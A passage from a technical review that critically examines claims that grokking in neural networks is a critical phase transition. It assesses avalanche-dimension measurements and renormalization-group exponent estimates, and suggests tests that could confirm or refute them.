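A different search for criticality uses the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) borrows a model of earthquakes in which stress at one point can set off its neighbours. The $N$ weights of a network are placed on an artificial random graph, and each starts with its slope as its value. A weight whose slope is among the largest 10% is over the threshold and passes 30% of its value to its neighbours,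 which can push them over the threshold too. This continues for up to 20 rounds. The size $s$ of the *avalanche* is the total number of times a weight was over the threshold.

Wang then compared networks of different sizes and fitted the largest avalanche to

$$s_{\max} \propto N^{D}.$$

He calls $D$ the effective dimension. For random, independent slopes, he found $D \approx 1$ on every graph he tried. This value is almost built into the method, because the threshold always selects a tenth of the weights to start the avalanche. If $D$ differs slightly from 1, the number of events *per weight* varies slowly with network size.

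#### Eight networks that learn XOR

In the first study, Wang trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are fully connected networks, to learn XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. He used networks of eight sizes, from 81 to 2,001 weights, with six random starts each. He split each run at the moment when the network got all cases right and found $D = 0.90 \pm 0.02$ before it and $1.20 \pm 0.02$ after it. These values mean that the largest network had about 27% fewer events per weight than the smallest before the split and about 90% more after it.

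The networks trained on all four XOR cases, leaving no unseen examples, so the sudden improvement was in training and was not grokking. Wang acknowledges this difference and considers it an advantage because it isolates the change in the gradient.

Wang says that fitting a power law to the avalanches of a single network is unreliable over less than 1.5 powers of ten, so he relies on comparing networks of different sizes. But those sizes span only 1.4 powers of ten, so the comparison has the same limitation. The data fall very close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, but so would any quantity roughly proportional to $N$. When he combined all stages of training, he got $D = 1.00 \pm 0.02$ with an almost perfect fit even though the exponent had drifted from 0.90 to 1.20, so a good fit does not show that the exponent is stable.

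#### The opposite direction in transformers

The companion study of transformers, Wang (2026), *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, reports a change in the opposite direction, although the first paper says it found the identical pattern. $D$ fell from $1.12 \pm 0.02$ before grokking to $0.92 \pm 0.02$ after it. The transformers learned addition modulo 59 with 80% of the sums for training, so this was grokking in the usual sense. The six model sizes ranged from 6,635 to 115,003 weights, a span of only 1.2 powers of ten. Leaving out the smallest or largest size changed $D$ by up to 0.08, as much as the gap between the later value and 1, although Wang reports that the earlier value stayed clearly above 1 and the later value clearly below it.

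Both kinds of network pass through $D = 1$ and end on the other side. This counts against Wang's interpretation of the two directions as evidence that a shared critical state at $D = 1$ attracts both kinds. He also describes $D = 1$ as a boundary between two phases, which would push networks away. Since random slopes give $D \approx 1$ too, crossing this value means only that a small deviation has changed sign. If a rise and a fall both count as confirmation, the direction cannot test the theory. The crossing also does not coincide exactly with grokking, since $D$ was already $0.89 \pm 0.03$ at that moment, and $0.91 \pm 0.03$ in a second set of transformers that learned addition modulo 47.

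The pattern also depends on how one aligns the runs. The transformers grokked at very different times, from epoch 29 to epoch 3,000 across the widths Wang trained. He therefore measured time relative to each run's own grokking epoch $g$, as $t = (\text{epoch} - g)/g$. Without this step, there was no evident crossing of $D = 1$. Alignment is reasonable when events happen at different times, but it compares networks of different ages. At $t = -0.5$, a network that groks at epoch 100 is at epoch 50, while one that groks at epoch 1,000 is at epoch 500. Suppose that the number of events per weight changes slowly with age as $\text{epoch}^{\,u}$, for reasons unrelated to grokking, and that $g$ varies with size as $N^{w}$. At any fixed $t$, the fit would then give

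$$D = 1 + uw.$$

With $w = 1/2$ and $u = 1/4$, this is 1.125, close to the value Wang found before grokking. If the drift slows or reverses later in training, $D$ changes too. Assigning the grokking times to the wrong runs and repeating the analysis would show how much of the pattern comes from alignment.

Wang did compare these runs with transformers that had not grokked. At epoch 100, $D$ was about 1.75 for the runs that never grokked and 1.02 for those that later grokked or already had. He suggests using this difference as an early warning. But the runs that failed to grok came from all the available widths, while the rest came from only six, so the two exponents describe different sets of sizes. He also found that $D$ barely changed when he computed avalanches on copies of the gradient, which left training unaffected. This rules out interference with training as the source of the result,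 but not the effects of age and size.

It is also unclear whether $D$ measures correlations between weights, as Wang proposes. The graph is unrelated to the network's own connections, and the real slopes differ from his random ones in the distribution of their values as well as in their correlations. Shuffling the real slopes among the weights would preserve that distribution and remove most of the correlations.

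Even if $D$ does reflect correlations, it plays a different role from a magnet's critical exponents. Those describe the critical point, and estimates of them converge as the magnet gets larger. Wang's $D$ changes between stages of training, and neither study measures whether the improvement itself becomes sharper as the number of weights grows.

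## Critical exponents computed by coarse-graining a network's neurons

Finite-size scaling estimates critical exponents by comparing whole systems of different sizes. For a magnet, RG gives the same exponents independently, from the slopes of the coarse-graining map, and agreement between the two methods is strong evidence of a critical point. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Min Chen, Junqi Wang and colleagues tried both methods on grokking and report that the exponents agree within 1–10%.

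### A dictionary between training and magnetism

Their network adds two numbers modulo 97. It has one layer of 500 hidden neurons, each of which squares its weighted input, and it trains on half of the 9,409 possible sums with AdamW, at a weight decay of 15. Chen and colleagues trained 30 copies, each with its own starting weights and its own random half of the sums. All 30 reached 99% test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182. To apply the theory of magnets, they paired the following quantities:

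| Magnet | Network |
|---|---|
| Inverse temperature | Training epoch |
| Magnetic field | Weight decay, with the sign reversed |
| Magnetization | Total squared length of the weights, $S$ |
| Susceptibility | Variance of $S$ across the 30 runs |
| Heat capacity | Variance of the training loss across the runs |

Weight decay is the most natural counterpart to an external magnetic field. An L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$ adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}S$ to the loss, where $S$ is the sum of the squared weights, much as a field $h$ adds $-hM$ to the energy of a magnet with magnetization $M$. Chen and colleagues point out that AdamW does not add this term to the loss, because it shrinks the weights in a separate step.

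The entry for temperature is a looser analogy. Near a minimum of the loss, gradient descent shrinks the error along a direction of curvature $m$ in proportion to $e^{-m\tau}$, where $\tau$ is training time. At equilibrium, the probability that a magnet is in a given state of energy $E$ is proportional to $e^{-E/kT}$, so the formulas match if $\tau$ stands in for $1/kT$. But a network at epoch 145 is still changing, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are not strictly samples from an equilibrium distribution.

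### From 500 neurons to two couplings

The spin of neuron $i$ is $s_i$, the squared length of all its incoming and outgoing weights. The coupling $J_{ij}$ between two neurons is the second derivative of the training loss with respect to $s_i$ and $s_j$. Chen and colleagues compute it exactly by rescaling each neuron's activation:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{1}{2n}\cdot\frac{a_i \cdot a_j}{s_i}\cdot\frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{s_j}.$$

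Here $a_i$ lists the activations of neuron $i$ on all the training sums, $u_i$ lists its output weights, and $n$ is the number of target values. Two neurons couple strongly if they are active on the same sums and have similar or opposite effects on the outputs.

Hidden neurons have no positions, so the next step gives them some. It looks for numbers $v_i$ that minimize

$$\sum_{i<j} |J_{ij}|\,(v_i - v_j)^2,$$

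with their mean fixed at zero and the sum of their squares at one. The solution, called the *Fiedler vector*, tends to place strongly coupled neurons close together. Chen and colleagues keep only the order of the neurons and treat them as 500 evenly spaced sites on a line.

They then merge the first neuron with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. The spin of a block is the average of its two spins, and the coupling between two blocks is the sum of the four couplings between their members. They summarize the result with $K_1$, the average absolute coupling between nearest neighbours on the line, and $K_2$, the same average for next-nearest neighbours.

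Chen and colleagues computed these before and after merging for 13 epochs and five weight decays, which gave 65 pairs of points. To these they fitted $K' \approx c + TK$, giving most weight to points near epoch 145 and weight decay 15. They call this setting the grokking centre. The fitted matrix is

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} -0.4458 & 2.7169 \\ 0.8685 & 0.4008 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 1.571 and −1.616, and the base-2 logarithms of their absolute values are 0.651 and 0.692. Changing the weight decay moves the couplings mainly along the first eigenvector, so Chen and colleagues take 0.651 as the field exponent $y_h$ and 0.692 as the temperature exponent $y_t$.

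Symmetry would forbid this assignment in a magnet. Flipping every spin reverses the effect of a field but leaves the interactions between pairs unchanged, so a map between pair couplings, such as Hohm's, has no magnetic direction. Chen and colleagues identify the directions by alignment because, they note, networks lack this symmetry.

### Five exponents from two numbers

With dimension $d = 1$ for the line of neurons, the formulas for magnets give $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\nu$ from $y_t$ and $y_h$. They also give $\alpha = 2 - d/y_t$, which describes how the heat capacity diverges, and $\delta = y_h/(d - y_h)$. At the critical point, the order parameter responds to a field $h$ as $h^{1/\delta}$. The direct values come from separate fits to the training runs. The last column, calculated here for comparison, sets both growth exponents to 2/3.

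| Exponent | From the map | Direct estimate | Difference | If $y_t = y_h = 2/3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | 0.556 | 0.549 | 1.2% | 0.5 |
| $\beta$ | 0.503 | 0.545 | 8.3% | 0.5 |
| $\gamma$ | 0.438 | 0.480 | 9.7% | 0.5 |
| $\nu$ | 1.444 | 1.400 | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| $\delta$ | 1.870 | 2.001 | 7.0% | 2 |

The five agreements are not independent, because two nearly equal numbers determine every value in the second column. The diagonal entries of $T$ nearly cancel, so its eigenvalues are almost equal and opposite. The map therefore gives, in effect, a single exponent of about 0.67. Guessing 2/3 matches the direct estimates as well as the fitted matrix does, with an average difference of 5.9% in both cases.

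Even so, one number fits five measurements notably well. The direct estimates also roughly satisfy relations that they did not have to. For example, $\alpha + 2\beta + \gamma$ should equal 2 and comes to 2.12. The significance of both results depends on how firmly the data determine each number.

### A growth factor below zero

Merging by a factor $b_1$ and then by $b_2$ should have the same effect as merging once by $b_1b_2$. Efrati and colleagues use this rule to show that a growth factor must have the form $b^y$. This is positive for any real $y$, so a growth factor of −1.616 does not correspond to a real scaling exponent.

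It does correspond to a complex exponent, $y \approx 0.69 + 4.53i$. *Discrete scale invariance and complex dimensions* explains that such exponents can occur when a map relates only certain scales, such as successive doublings. Power laws then acquire ripples that repeat at regular intervals on a logarithmic axis. In the paper's examples, the ripples range in size from about one part in 10,000 to 10% or more.

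In the network's map, however, deviations along the main temperature direction change sign at each merging step, so a network slightly before the transition would land on the other side of it after one step and return after the next. In the Migdal-Kadanoff map, a coupling stays on its own side of the critical value. Hohm's calculation also had a negative factor, −0.39, but it was harmless because it belonged to a direction in which deviations shrink.

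Chen and colleagues attribute the eigenvalue's negative sign to keeping only two couplings rather than to a physical alternation. They square the eigenvalue to get 2.61 for a change of scale of 4, which gives $y_t = 0.692$ again. Squaring any negative eigenvalue gives the same exponent as taking its absolute value, so this step cannot confirm the exponent. Merging the 250 blocks again and fitting a map from the original couplings to the twice-merged ones would test it.

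### Is the grokking centre a fixed point?

Eigenvalues of a coarse-graining map give critical exponents only at a fixed point. Chen and colleagues chose epoch 145 because average test accuracy rises fastest there. That criterion does not involve the couplings, so it does not establish that they are at a fixed point.

A scaling argument suggests that the centre is not a fixed point of this map. Tripling every coupling in a network would leave the order of the neurons unchanged and triple both $K$ and $K'$. If $K$ determines $K'$, then every multiple of a fixed point is also a fixed point, and $T$ must have an eigenvalue of exactly 1, but its eigenvalues are 1.57 and −1.62. So either the centre is not a fixed point, or two numbers are too few to determine the merged couplings.

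The size of the eigenvalues also depends on the convention that a block's spin is the average of its two spins. If it were their sum instead, $S$ would stay the same after merging, and the same energy would require couplings a quarter as large. Dividing $T$ by 4 gives eigenvalues of 0.39 and −0.40, so both directions would shrink and neither would be relevant. Ising spins are ±1 at every scale, so their size can't be chosen this way. For spins that can take any value, physicists choose the scale that gives the map a fixed point.

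That choice would probably lower the eigenvalues here too. If four couplings are similar in size and have random signs, their sum is typically 1.5 to 2 times as large as one of them. If merging doubles the couplings at the centre, for instance, keeping their size constant means dividing $T$ by 2, which changes its eigenvalues to 0.79 and −0.81.

The merging step also leaves out fluctuations. Chen and colleagues assume that the two neurons in a block change by the same amount, and they add up the existing couplings, whereas decimation sums over all states of a removed spin.

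The fit relies on few data. Five of the 65 points (the centre, epochs 140 and 150, and weight decays 14 and 16) carry about 97% of the total weight in the fit, and each row has three unknowns. The points also vary mostly along the magnetic direction, so they provide little information about the other direction. The table of exponents has no error bars, which makes it hard to tell whether agreement within 10% is better than should be expected from this fit. Repeating the fit with wider and narrower windows would help.

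### How local is the line?

In the Fiedler order, the average coupling between two neurons falls steadily as they get farther apart in the order. Pairs in the shortest fortieth of the distance range, up to about 12 places apart, couple 2.1 times as strongly as pairs in the longest fortieth. When the same neurons are ordered randomly, coupling does not decline with distance.

This is a weak kind of locality. Most pairs of neurons are far apart, so pairs separated by more than 12 places still account for over 90% of the total coupling. In the standard Ising chain, only nearest neighbours are directly coupled.

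Sorting could produce a decline of this size without any geometry. Suppose that the coupling between two neurons is the product of their sizes, as in a Curie-Weiss magnet with unequal spins. This is plausible because, in the formula for $J_{ij}$, doubling all of a neuron's weights doubles its couplings. The Fiedler vector then sorts the neurons by size, except that the smallest ends up at the same end as the largest. Neighbours have similar sizes, while the farthest pairs combine a large neuron with a small one. If the sizes are evenly spread and the largest is five times the smallest, near pairs couple about 2.1 times as strongly as far ones. Shuffling the neurons also destroys an order by size, so the random order does not rule this explanation out, but dividing out the sizes before sorting would.

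The choice of $d = 1$ creates a further difficulty, because a one-dimensional magnet with short-range interactions has no phase transition above absolute zero. Couplings that decay slowly with distance can produce one. But Chen and colleagues check the dimension using the relation $d\nu = 2 - \alpha$, which they say assumes short-range interactions, and get 1.04 from the direct estimates. If the couplings are long-range, this check is not justified.

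### What the direct estimates measure

$S$ is positive before, during and after grokking, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so they subtract its average at epoch 145. The difference is zero at that epoch by definition and generally non-zero on both sides, whereas a magnetization is zero throughout the hot phase.

Other networks also keep much of their weight norm, with no sign of a phase in which it vanishes. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tracked the weights of networks with two hidden layers on similar tasks. In the 14 runs with a clear delay between memorization and generalization, the norm typically fell to 42% of its value at memorization by the time the network generalized, so the squared norm fell to about 18%.

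The fits for $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ each cover about half a power of ten in distance from the centre. The one for $\beta$ uses epochs 180 to 256, up to 77% beyond the supposed critical point. A smooth curve can easily look like a power law over such a short range. If $S$ approached its final value exponentially with a time constant of 58 epochs, the same window would give an exponent of 0.55, close to the reported 0.545. That time constant is plausible, because weight decay alone shrinks the weights by a factor of $e$ in 67 epochs at these settings. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the exponential curve would fall from about 0.7 to 0.3 across the window, while a power law would have a constant slope.

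The direct estimate of $\delta$ is harder to explain in this way. At epoch 145, the change in $S$ grew roughly as the square root of the change in weight decay, whereas a smooth response would be proportional to the change in weight decay when that change is small. Measurements at more values close to 15 would show whether the square-root relation persists there.

#### Two candidates for the critical epoch

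The variance of $S$ peaks at epoch 118, and test accuracy rises fastest at epoch 145. In a finite magnet, the susceptibility peak can also lie away from the true critical point, but the peak approaches that point as the magnet grows. The 27-epoch gap would therefore be acceptable if it shrank in larger systems.

The value of $\gamma$ depends strongly on the epoch from which distance is measured. Chen and colleagues measured from epoch 145 and fitted the fall in variance between epochs 153 and 171, which gave an exponent of 0.48. Measuring from the peak at epoch 118 would give about 1.4 for the same fall.

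Small differences in timing between runs could explain both the peak in the variance of $S$ and its position. If every run follows the same curve but some are a few epochs ahead of others, the variance of $S$ is approximately the variance of the time shifts multiplied by the squared slope of the curve, so it peaks where $S$ changes fastest. This can happen even if no neuron influences another. One could test this explanation by aligning the runs in time and checking whether the peak remains.

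#### Thirty runs with thirty data sets

In a magnet with impurities, heat makes each sample fluctuate over time, and the impurities differ between samples. Susceptibility measures the thermal fluctuations. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the random half of the sums corresponds to the impurities because it stays fixed during training and differs between runs. They say that averages over such runs can differ from thermal averages. With one run per data set, they cannot separate the two kinds of variation.

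*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* handles this better because all 50 runs at a given setting share one data split, so their variance comes from the starting weights and the training. Training several networks on each of several splits would measure both this variance and the variance due to the choice of split.

The disorder also raises a question about $\nu$, because the values here, 1.40 and 1.44, are below a bound for transitions driven by random impurities. A theorem states that the exponent from finite-size scaling must be at least $2/d$ for such transitions, which is 2 on a line. In *Revisiting the Theory of Finite Size Scaling in Disordered Systems*, Pázmándi, Scalettar and Zimányi argue that this bound comes from letting the number of impurities vary between samples, and they get the weaker bound $1/d$ if the number is fixed. They also argue that a system's true exponent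 can be below $2/d$. Chen and colleagues always train on exactly half of the sums, so their setup is closer to the fixed-number case, and their values satisfy the weaker bound. Neither bound strictly applies, however, because training time drives their transition, rather than the amount of disorder. *Disorder in quantum many-body systems* (2018) describes questions about how the finite-size scaling exponent relates to the true one as unresolved.

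### One width, one merging step

The direct value of $\nu$ comes from runs at seven moduli $p$. Chen and colleagues recorded when each run first reached 50% test accuracy and found that the relative spread of these times fell as $p^{-1/1.4}$, so doubling $p$ cuts it by about 39%. The map's value comes from halving the number of neurons. Comparing the two values therefore assumes that $p$, the number of possible answers, and the number of neurons act as the same length, which they list as a hypothesis.

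All of these networks have 500 hidden neurons, so the experiments do not show how the transition depends on the length of the line. Training networks with 250, 500 and 1,000 neurons would be a more direct test. If merging is a valid RG step, a merged 500-neuron network should behave like a network trained with 250 neurons at a different epoch and weight decay, which the map should predict. Peraza Coppola and colleagues passed a test of this kind when they matched a system with 500 examples to one with 1,000.

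Merging neurons more than once would also let researchers look for scaling directly, as neuroscientists do with recordings of brain cells. *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons* (2018) suggests that a probability distribution that stays the same under repeated coarse-graining "may be the most fundamental test for criticality". Chen and colleagues work with derivatives of the loss and do not track such a distribution. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) raises the related concern that RG is a method for simplifying models, whereas recordings are data.

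Even repeated scaling does not prove that a network is critical. Morrell and colleagues (2020), in *Latent dynamical variables produce signatures of spatiotemporal criticality in large biological systems*, simulated neurons that do not interact and respond only to a few slowly changing shared influences. Coarse-graining them reproduced the scaling found in recordings, within experimental error. By contrast, Nascimento, Castro and Cambrainha (2025), in *The phenomenological renormalization group in neuronal models near criticality*, applied the method to models with known critical points and found scaling only very close to those points. Training gives all 500 hidden neurons a slowly changing shared influence, so Morrell's explanation must be ruled out here too.

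### Would the exponents recur?

Universality would require $y_t$ and $y_h$, and hence all five exponents, to stay the same when irrelevant details change, although the critical epoch and weight decay could differ. Chen and colleagues tested one operation, one width and one optimizer, so their result describes a single kind of network. For other networks, researchers have mostly measured how long grokking takes, which does not give these exponents.

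Kataria fitted the grokking time to a product of powers across 297 runs, covering three network widths and two tasks. The time was inversely proportional to the fraction of data used for training, raised to the power 1.95 for addition modulo 113 and 2.12 for division modulo 97. These exponents agree well, given the standard error of 0.12 on the combined estimate. But they apply to the data fraction itself, not to its distance from a threshold. The fit also improved when the effect of weight decay was allowed to depend on the amount of data, whereas a single universal exponent would not vary with it.

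Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, did measure distance from a threshold. For four-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97, he put the critical weight decay at 0.0158 and found that the grokking time was inversely proportional to the distance above it raised to the power 0.757. He calls this exponent $\nu$, but it describes a time, so it is not comparable with the 1.44 above. His confidence interval, 0.725 to 0.799, does not account for uncertainty in the threshold. Much of the weight-decay range is also far from the threshold. Between weight decays of 0.1 and 2, where the time fell from 1,090 to 83 epochs, the distance from 0.0158 is nearly the same as the weight decay itself.

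The exponents for weight decay disagree between studies. Yang's one-layer transformer gave 1.23 on the same sums, Verma's gave 0.757, and Kataria's networks gave 0.64. Verma also found thresholds from 0.014 to 0.051 in three other architectures. A more useful comparison would use exponents measured close to each threshold. Verma makes no claim about a universality class.

Comparisons between tasks are also inconclusive. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports scaling exponents of 1.27, 1.18 and 1.13 for an early sign of grokking in three families of tasks, and suggests that a value above 1 is universal. Tasks in the same universality class must have equal exponents, and it is not yet clear whether these three differ by more than chance. Bi and colleagues' exponents were too unstable to compare across operations, and Wang's avalanche exponent moved in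 opposite directions in his two tasks.

Theory could help test measured exponents more firmly, because deriving an exponent before measuring it leaves less room to adjust the critical point or the fitting window. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2022) derives exact critical exponents for two solvable models of grokking, then compares the predictions with networks that learn the rules of a cellular automaton.

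Changing the optimizer would be a particularly useful next test. Chen, Kataria, Verma, Bi and their colleagues all used AdamW, and Verma left other optimizers for later work. With plain gradient descent, weight decay does add a term proportional to $S$ to the loss, so the same experiment would test universality and better justify the magnetic field in Chen and colleagues' dictionary.
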